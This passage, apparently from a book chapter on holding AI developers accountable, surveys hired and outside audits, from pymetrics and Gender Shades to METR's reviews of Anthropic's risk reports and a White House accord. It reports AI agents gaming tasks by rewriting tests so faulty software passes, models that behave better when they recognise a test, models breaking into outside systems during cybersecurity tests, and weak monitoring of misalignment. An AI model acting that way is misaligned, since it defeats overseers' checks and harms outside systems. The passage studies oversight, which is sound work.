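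Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI had wanted to report the agents' message board in June 2026. The act reserves "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and a few agents exchanging messages would not obviously have met that test. Her better argument would have been that the company was violating its own published framework, since the act requires large developers to follow the one they publish. But OpenAI writes that framework, and leaving commitments out reduces the number of breaches employees can safely report.

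## Outside auditors whom the developer hires or invites

A hired audit is an examination by an outside party that the developer selects, invites or pays. The auditor can report the developer's failings without risking a job there, and if the developer lets her in, she can read records that no journalist or campaign group could obtain. But she works on the company's terms, which makes hired audits a hard case for accountability. The company usually chooses her, decides which files and staff she can consult, and may control what she publishes.

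A hired auditor can still hold the developer accountable, but only weakly if the developer can decline her questions or edit her report. She can do so more effectively if their agreement guarantees her access and her right to publish. Whether the result is a real audit or audit-washing therefore depends largely on terms the two sides settle before the work begins.

### Evaluation, verification and audits of conduct

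Suppose a developer announces that its chatbot refuses 99 percent of requests for help with making weapons. An outsider could evaluate the model by sending it her own requests and counting the refusals, for which she would need little from the company beyond the product. She could verify the claim by asking for the company's test questions and results and checking whether they support the figure. Or she could audit the company's conduct by finding out who chose the questions, whether anyone discarded unfavourable results, and whether the directors saw them before the launch.

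A good result in one of these kinds of audit is weak evidence about the others. No tester with access only to OpenAI's finished models could have discovered that some monitors were off before the Hugging Face break-in. A company can also make an accurate claim about a minor feature of a dangerous product.

### The pymetrics audit

In 2020 pymetrics sold software that screened job applicants using short computer games designed to measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. The company trained a separate model for each client and job. It promised that its models would avoid two kinds of discrimination under the Civil Rights Act of 1964: treating people differently because of their group (disparate treatment), and using a process that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage (disparate impact).

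For disparate impact, pymetrics used the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of harm. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the model selects 60 men (30 percent) and 42 women (21 percent). The ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70, so the model fails. It would have to select at least 48 women to pass.

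The rule is easy to apply but crude. For example, a model might select 30 of 100 white men, 26 of 100 white women, 26 of 100 Black men and 20 of 100 Black women. The selection rate is 28 percent for men and 23 percent for women, a ratio of 0.82. The rates for white and Black applicants are also 28 and 23 percent, so the model passes on both sex and race. But it selects Black women only two-thirds as often as white men, and the 1978 guidelines do not require that comparison.

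Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University described their audit of the company in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). They asked five questions, which Kun lists:

1. Had pymetrics implemented its four-fifths test correctly?
2. Did it feed demographic data into its models?
3. Could an attacker corrupt the training so that a model treated groups differently?
4. Did the company have checks to stop an employee from producing an unfair model, by accident or on purpose?
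5. Did it make assumptions about the data or the training that could defeat the four-fifths test?

The answers satisfied the auditors, who wrote that pymetrics had "passed the audit", subject to stated limitations.

The company paid the university roughly 100,000 dollars for this work, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. The auditors got far more help than an uninvited group could expect, as employees introduced them to the system and helped them with its code. They also agreed to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before they published it. This softened the sanction, because the company could have announced a repair along with the fault. But the deadline also gave pymetrics a reason to make the repair quickly and, unlike a veto, did not let it suppress the finding.

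Kun finds no debate stage in the pymetrics audit because the auditors formed their judgment among themselves. Company staff were among the paper's authors, so there must have been plenty of conversation, but pymetrics never seems to have had to defend its standard. The auditors checked the company's claim to be fair against its own definition of fairness. Their five questions didn't cover whether the games identified good workers or whether a disabled applicant had a reasonable chance of doing well at them. An employer who heard only that pymetrics had passed an audit could easily assume that the auditors had checked both.

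### What Anthropic let METR see

METR, the nonprofit that surveyed developers' safety policies, also reviews Anthropic's risk reports by invitation. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models.

In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models and a critique by an internal team. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

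In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. This time, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim. By May, METR (2026) had written an updated review that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to publish in a new version of the report. So an auditor with no power to punish seems to have got the company to correct its argument.

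METR's October 2026 review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

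The public could read only a redacted version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld led the reviewers to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider would therefore have come away with too favourable an impression, and it took an auditor with access to the internal version to warn her. (The report also contains a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, the company's own model, which is hard to count as an outside opinion.)

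Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but the reviewers knew about the veto while they were writing, and another company might have used it. METR could not require Anthropic to improve its monitoring or hold back a model.

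### More access and more redactions

METR had much better access for its next assessment. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), from 12 August to 29 October Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and let METR talk to its researchers. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

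The extra access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but, as METR pointed out, "about two" would have been more informative.

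In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had recently revised its threshold for automated research, so the auditor was applying a standard that the company could change. Most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other plausible assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

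Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but it had to ask readers to trust its judgment more than it liked. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the problem and replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it in confidence to a regulator or a second auditor, who could tell the public whether METR had read it correctly.

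METR's only sanction was publicity, which is a less predictable punishment than it appears. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with chief executive Dario Amodei's calls for a slowdown. This embarrassed Anthropic, but the company had just filed for a stock-market listing, and some investors may have welcomed the news that it was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

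An auditor can also improve a company's conduct before she reports anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic might have discovered the missed transcripts anyway, but preparing records for an outsider helps a company learn what they contain.

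### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and proposed that every frontier developer do the same. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has. Anthropic would have no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

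Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges doubts that accounting rules would let METR staff with such ties audit Anthropic.

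The objection about authority seems right to me only if one expects METR to do a bank supervisor's job.

A bank supervisor works for a government that can fine or close the bank, but no body with similar powers backs METR. The social ties are also a weakness, though METR still publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice in 2026. METR is useful as a source of information for somebody with more power, but it is unclear who that would be.

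### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI) signed a voluntary accord on AI. Each company promised to monitor its models' safety, set up "robust internal controls", engage an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports. The signatories left open the possibility of later making these steps law, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

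The accord sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees it, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Nobody set a deadline for the auditors to finish, so the committees may first meet with no audit to review and with standards only a few days old.

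The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump argued that the companies have enough at stake to behave well. "They're really going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also presented AI as a race with China that has no second place, so any rule that slows American companies has a downside. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, saw a balance between regulation and the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

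Critics doubted that the companies' interests match the public's. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public suffers when developers make unsafe decisions. NPR notes that the companies were already taking, or had already committed to, some of the promised steps.

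The accord's main advantage is speed. The companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, and Congress rarely passes anything that quickly. Trump's argument from self-interest is sound for accidents that hurt the developer but, as with internal review, much weaker for harm to strangers. Rivals have a motive to expose each other, but each company hires its own auditor, and none of the four promises gives one company a right to inspect another.

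The signatories also did not define a suitable auditor. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or exclude the major risks from the audit. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and methods, independent checks on the quality of their work, and reports that list what the audit left out. She is chief executive of Schellman, which sells such audits and would probably gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Her criticism is still correct, but her commercial interest may explain why none of these conditions would change who pays the auditor.

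An industry body could supply the missing definitions. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the task force's chair, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have long had such an organisation, which can fine and expel its members. But it acts under a federal statute and the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an AI body without similar backing could do little to a company that chose to leave.

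### Does payment corrupt the auditor?

Accountants have faced this problem for much longer. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about 25 million dollars for auditing the energy company Enron and about 27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts in accounts that Andersen had approved. We can't tell from one scandal whether the fees led Andersen to approve the accounts, since its staff might have been careless or deceived. Congress responded in 2002 by giving the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, restricting the other services that auditors can sell to a client, and creating a public board to inspect auditors, but the client still pays for the audit.

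An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for some plants but not others. They describe the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

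The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers revisited a sample of the plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

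Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditor also reported more honestly at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from the auditors' characters.

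Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the plants that had polluted most. This is arguably the more important result, since accurate reports don't reduce pollution by themselves.

An invented example shows why the new rules could work. Suppose an auditor earns 1 million dollars from a client and has a 50 percent chance of losing the contract if she reports a serious fault. Reporting it costs her 500,000 dollars on average. If she hides the fault, she has a 5 percent chance of being caught and losing 4 million dollars in other business, so hiding it costs her only 200,000 dollars on average. Random assignment removes the cost of reporting, because the client can't decide whether to hire her again. Back-checks that raise the chance of discovery to 20 percent increase the average cost of hiding the fault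 to 800,000 dollars. With these numbers, either change alone would make reporting the cheaper choice, but the Gujarat experiment introduced its changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

The experiment's findings apply only partly to AI. A back-checker can measure the same chimney again, but two competent teams could read Anthropic's risk report and disagree in good faith. Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign at random, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier model. And Gujarat's audit reports went to a regulator that could close a plant, while reports under the accord go to a committee of the company's own board.

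### The terms of an independent audit

The arrangements so far differ on who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see and who controls publication:

| Arrangement | Selection | Payment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics | The company | The company | Code and help from staff | By the auditors, after up to 30 days for repairs |
| METR, October 2026 | Anthropic invited METR | No fee, under METR's stated policy | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
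| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic invited METR | No fee, under METR's stated policy | Internal data and interviews, but Anthropic could decline requests | METR controlled its conclusions and Anthropic could redact evidence |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Not specified in the four promises | Reports go to a board committee |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | A central fund | The plant's emissions | Reports go to the regulator |

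Congress could settle these terms by law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, had not become law by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic has written its own draft, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He does not think it is clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so many state AI laws.

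Whether any such bill improves on the accord will depend heavily on the same four terms. The Gujarat method of selecting auditors would be hard to copy while so few auditors are qualified, but an agency could assign them from a short approved list or limit how many years an auditor stays with one developer. Payment is easier to reform. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, which could pay auditors a fixed fee whatever they find. The levy would cost frontier developers very little compared with what they spend on training.

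Auditors need a legal right of access to records and staff, with a penalty for developers that refuse. Lindberg sets the same minimum for accountability. Without these powers, a developer can comply by inviting an auditor in and then declining awkward requests, as Anthropic was free to do.

Publication is the most difficult term, because some of the evidence could help a rival or an attacker. A law could let the auditor publish her conclusions without the developer's consent and send the full evidence to a regulator, which would decide on disputed redactions. The developer could still argue for secrecy, but it would have to persuade a regulator that had read the evidence.

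## Audits by outside groups that publish what they find

A stakeholder audit is an examination that the developer did not commission. A group can begin one by choosing a product and testing it, and if it never asks the developer for access, it doesn't have to bargain over redactions. Newspapers, university laboratories and civil rights organisations all run such audits. They choose the question, judge the answer by their own standard and decide what to publish. Pymetrics, by contrast, paid for its audit and supplied the standard.

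In return, the group gives up the help that pymetrics and Anthropic gave their auditors. It usually sees only what a customer sees, and the developer can ignore its questions. Whether it can hold a developer to account depends on how much it can learn from the product alone and whether publishing the result has consequences for the developer.

Writers on AI use different labels for this kind of audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls an auditor "internal" if she has a contract with the company, even if she works for an outside firm. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) uses "third-party" only for auditors who have no contract with the developer, a group that includes regulators. A stakeholder audit is a third-party audit by someone without a regulator's powers.

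### Testing a product from outside

The method is older than the internet. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Researchers later sent employers equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha and counted the replies. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed similar tests for online platforms and described five designs:

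| Design | What the auditor does | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program | Shows the rules directly | Companies keep their code secret |
| User audit | Surveys users or collects data they donate | Leaves the platform undisturbed | Volunteers may be unrepresentative |
| Scraping audit | Runs a script that sends many requests and saves the replies | Gathers a lot of data | Often breaks the terms of service |
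| Sock puppet audit | Creates fake accounts that differ in one trait | Can isolate a cause | Requires deception |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to use the platform as instructed | Carries less legal risk | Can be expensive |

Sandvig and colleagues expected little from audits that rely on reading the code. The discussion site Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed about what it did. This problem is worse for modern AI models, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as rules.

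Outside groups can audit a system without access to its inner workings by creating matched test accounts and comparing what each is shown. Suppose a group suspects that a job site shows women fewer advertisements for executive posts. It creates 1,000 accounts with the same age, location and browsing history, and randomly makes each one male or female. If 200 of 500 male accounts see an executive post, but only 120 of 500 female accounts do, the gap is far too large to be chance. Because sex was assigned at random, differences in experience or interests can't explain the gap either. But the group would need the company's records to tell whether the site's algorithm learned to prefer men or the advertisers asked for them.

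Sandvig and colleagues nonetheless thought crowdsourcing was the most promising design, largely for legal reasons. They thought a researcher risked legal trouble under American law by writing a program to imitate users, but not by paying people to follow the same script.

### From a suspicion to a published result

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that face-detection software worked on her dark-skinned face only when she wore a white mask. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) followed this up by testing commercial software that classifies people in photographs as male or female.

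Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, later divided the audit process into seven stages, after cataloguing 390 tools and interviewing 35 people who build or use them. Gender Shades shows what happens at each:

1. **Harms discovery.** The auditor identifies a product and a harm it might do. Buolamwini started from her own experience with the mask.
2. **Standards.** The auditor decides what counts as acceptable. Here the software had to work about equally well for men and women of every skin type.
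3. **Transparency infrastructure.** The auditor uses whatever channels the company provides. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii all sold public access to their classifiers, so the researchers needed no special permission.
4. **Data collection.** The auditor gathers the evidence that the company does not supply. Existing photo collections contained too few darker-skinned women, so the researchers assembled pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled the faces with a scale that dermatologists use for skin type.
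5. **Performance analysis.** The researchers compared error rates for darker and lighter men and women.
6. **Communication.** They published simple percentages and named the companies.
7. **Advocacy.** Buolamwini used the findings to campaign for limits on facial recognition.

No company's system misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8 to 34.7 percent. A company that checked sex and skin type separately would have underestimated the problem, which can also happen with the four-fifths rule.

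One of the auditors, Gebru, had a possible conflict of interest because she worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft had the lowest error rate for darker-skinned women. But Microsoft's result was still poor, with errors for one in five of these women, and anyone with similar photographs could repeat the test.

### Did publicity change the products?

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same photographs through the companies' updated products in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not covered. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified:

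| Company | In the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 | 8.7 |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Each new version improved most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out. This is some of the best evidence that an outside group can get a company to change its product without having any power to punish it.

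The comparison does not prove that publicity caused the change. Nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to audit first. The three companies they audited first knew what kind of test they might face again and could have tuned their software to it.

The companies had also begun some of the work before publication. In replies quoted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *New study reveals racial bias in facial recognition software*, Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve, and IBM announced a better service for that same month, which it could hardly have built in the days after the paper appeared. But the researchers had shown the companies their results beforehand, and the prospect of publication alone may have hurried the engineers.

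I think the audit probably made the repairs come sooner and focused them on how the systems performed for darker-skinned women, though we can't say how large its effect was.

The second test also checked the companies' claims about their repairs. IBM had promised a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found its error rate had fallen by only about half. IBM may have tested on different photographs, but a customer who relied on its announcement would still have expected much better software than she got.

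Amazon disputed its result, arguing among other things that the researchers had not tested its latest version. *Two-Face* (2021) reviews the later audits and reports that disparities also remained in the wider industry. It counts IBM's decision to stop developing facial recognition among the audits' good effects. That may give the audits too much credit, because IBM announced the decision in June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when selling the technology to police had become unpopular for other reasons.

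Fixing a flaw that an audit finds can also hurt the people the auditor meant to help. If facial recognition software gets better at recognising darker-skinned women, for example, a government can use it to track them more reliably. Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020) warn in *Saving Face* that audits of facial recognition can themselves harm the groups they are supposed to protect, partly because the auditor has to handle sensitive biometric data.

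### Scorecards for frontier developers

Several groups now publish regular comparisons of the companies that build the most capable models. Some groups grade what a company discloses, while others grade how it manages risk or how its models behave.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies' risk management in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected public documents, test results and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of eight outside experts then graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D-minus. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that is much smarter than people.

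When Reuters asked for comment, Google DeepMind promised to keep developing its safety work as its models advanced. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what looked like an automatic message.

The institute has an interest in low grades, since it called for a pause in AI development in 2023 and for a ban on superintelligence in 2025. The outside panel reduces this problem, though the institute chooses the panel and the indicators. A bigger problem is that the panel works mostly from documents. A company can raise its grade by publishing a good policy, and the panel has few ways to check whether the company follows it.

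Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower and measures only how much developers disclose. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 by December 2025. The researchers changed both the indicators and the set of companies, so the three scores are not strictly comparable. Publicity seemed to encourage disclosure at first, but the companies evidently did not feel obliged to stay as open.

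In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for which it ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated on their tasks. An agent can cheat by, for example, rewriting a test so that faulty software passes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

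Google's models appear near both ends of this ranking, so a buyer would learn little from a company average. The tracker is more useful for choosing between models than between companies, if the buyer's tasks resemble the scenarios. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in ordinary use.

Gray Swan sells AI security services, so it gains when customers worry about unsafe agents. One of its co-founders, Zico Kolter, chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release, and OpenAI's model did best in the tests. I know of no evidence that these interests affected the result, but they are a good reason for someone without ties to either company to repeat the tests. The tracker is only days old, so it is too early to tell whether the developers with poor scores will react as Microsoft and IBM did.

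### How publicity punishes

Kun treats publication as the penalty in this kind of accountability. The invented case of the skipped safety tests assumed that the developer would lose business because of an outside group's report. A real report can have that effect only if people learn of the finding, care about it and can act on it, and if their actions then affect the company.

A published finding drives away only the customers who hear of it, care about it and can easily switch to a rival. If 40 percent of a developer's customers hear of it, half of those care, and a quarter of those who care can easily switch, the developer loses 5 percent of its customers. That might be enough to persuade a company to make a cheap repair, but it won't persuade one to abandon a product its future depends on.

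Gender Shades met the conditions unusually well. The press covered it widely, and the fault it found was easy to understand. The software's customers were largely businesses, which could compare several similar products. The vendors could also fix the fault without giving up anything they wanted to sell. By contrast, most people who use a chatbot have probably never heard of the AI Safety Index, and those who have would find no alternative graded above a C+.

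Publicity can also put pressure on a developer through people other than customers. Engineers may not want to work for a company with a bad reputation, and a regulator may open an investigation. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) also describe a legal effect in *A relationship and not a thing*. Companies have a reason to stay ignorant of the harm their products do, because courts can hold them liable for ignoring dangers they knew about or could have foreseen. A developer that has received a detailed audit report will struggle to claim ignorance.

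The Center for AI Safety's statement of 18 November 2026, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", attracted publicity but involved no audit. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They numbered more than 1,000 within a week and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute.

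People certainly learned of it, and the signatories plainly cared. The timing gave some of the audience a way to act, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors could refuse to buy them. For customers the statement was less useful. Someone who left Anthropic on the strength of it would probably move to OpenAI or Google, and the AI Safety Index had graded neither of them higher. (Tegmark could consistently sign the statement and publish the index, because the best company in a group can still be unsafe.)

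It is also unclear what would satisfy the critics. IBM could retrain a classifier, but Anthropic would have to change its strategy. Less than three weeks after the statement, there was no public sign that it had.

The statement also falls short of accountability as Lindberg describes it, because a list of signatures gives the company no obvious occasion to explain itself. Unlike METR, the signatories did not examine Anthropic's internal records. METR's milder verdict doesn't strictly contradict theirs, since it covered Anthropic's existing models, while the signatories objected to the company's direction. The Center for AI Safety also has a tie to disclose, because its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised the rival developer xAI.

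Anthropic had indeed dropped its commitment to pause, and anyone could check that without an audit. But a reader who doubts the broader verdict has no test to repeat, so the company can more easily dismiss the verdict as opinion.

### What outsiders can't get

A stakeholder auditor has no general right to a developer's records. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually let in only people willing to say nice things about the technology. Others complained that a company controlling the data can choose what to share and may ask in advance what the researcher is looking for.

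A journalist in the same study was less bothered, and thought that inside access "can actually be a trap" because the company decides what the visitor sees, whereas the outputs are what affect people's lives. This argument is convincing for a hiring tool or a face classifier, but much less so for a frontier model that staff are using months before its release, when outsiders have no outputs to examine.

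Hartmann and colleagues explain that the European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms. The AI Act contains no such right for researchers or civil society. A university team can therefore ask a social network for data on how it recommends videos, but has no equivalent right to data from a company that makes software for screening job applicants.

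American researchers have worried more about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers. A website's terms of service often forbid scraping and fake accounts, and prosecutors could argue that breaking those terms made the access unauthorised. Sandvig and other researchers challenged the act in court with help from the American Civil Liberties Union. In 2020 a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms was not by itself a crime under the act, and a year later the Supreme Court read the act narrowly in a different case.

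Researchers now face less danger of prosecution, but a company can still close their accounts or sue them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers behind Ad Observer, a tool that let volunteers share the advertisements they saw with the researchers. Ojewale and colleagues recount that Facebook implied that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission had required this, and dropped that explanation only when the commission called it inaccurate. In 2023 X, the social network that has since merged with xAI, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research into hate speech on the site. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for what it had said. Even when a case is dismissed, defending it can cost a small charity a large part of its budget.

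In March 2024 hundreds of researchers signed a letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A voluntary promise would help honest researchers without burdening companies much, since they could still ban people who misuse a model. But the company would still judge who had acted in good faith. Sandvig and colleagues wanted the law to exempt audits in the public interest, which would leave that judgment to a court.

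Outside auditors are also short of money. The journalist who distrusted inside access described having to rebuild data-collection tools that constantly broke, and to consult lawyers before using any of them. Reddit and Twitter began charging heavily for data that researchers had relied on, which another auditor blamed on AI companies scraping the sites to train their models.

Findings also go out of date. The companies in Gender Shades had replaced all three products within seven months, so the original figures no longer described software on sale. Frontier developers often release new models faster than this. An auditor can respond by running the same tests on every release, as Gray Swan's tracker could do, but that takes steady funding, and a foundation may be more willing to pay for a new discovery than for repeating an old test.

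### Which audits lead to change

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022, together with work by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultants. Journalism had the most impact. For instance, investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice made Facebook stop using an audience tool for housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of an algorithm that had favoured rich urban patients for liver transplants.

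Campaigners and lawyers also had successes. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won a court order that stopped an algorithm from cutting benefits for people with developmental disabilities. The British group Foxglove fought an algorithm that had set students' A-level grades, and the government dropped it.

Most of the academic audits had no clear effect. They often did no more than measure a bias and publish the result, and only 14 percent of product audit abstracts mentioned accountability. Audits seemed to achieve more when they named a company, made a specific demand and reached the news, as Gender Shades did.

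The comparison is somewhat unfair to academics. Birhane and colleagues took a broad sample of academic papers but only two newsrooms, both famous for this sort of work, and the average newspaper would probably do less well. The cases also don't show that publicity alone was enough, because a court or a government department forced several of the changes, using evidence that outsiders had found or publicised.

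Ojewale and colleagues found a similar imbalance in auditors' tools. More than 100 tools analyse a model's performance, which is easier to automate than persuading a company to improve it. Only two tools help to communicate the results, and fewer than 15 help people to campaign on them.

Birhane and colleagues also repeat earlier critics' warning about audit-washing. They describe how the hiring company HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope. Critics complained that HireVue misrepresented the analysis. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces only after a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

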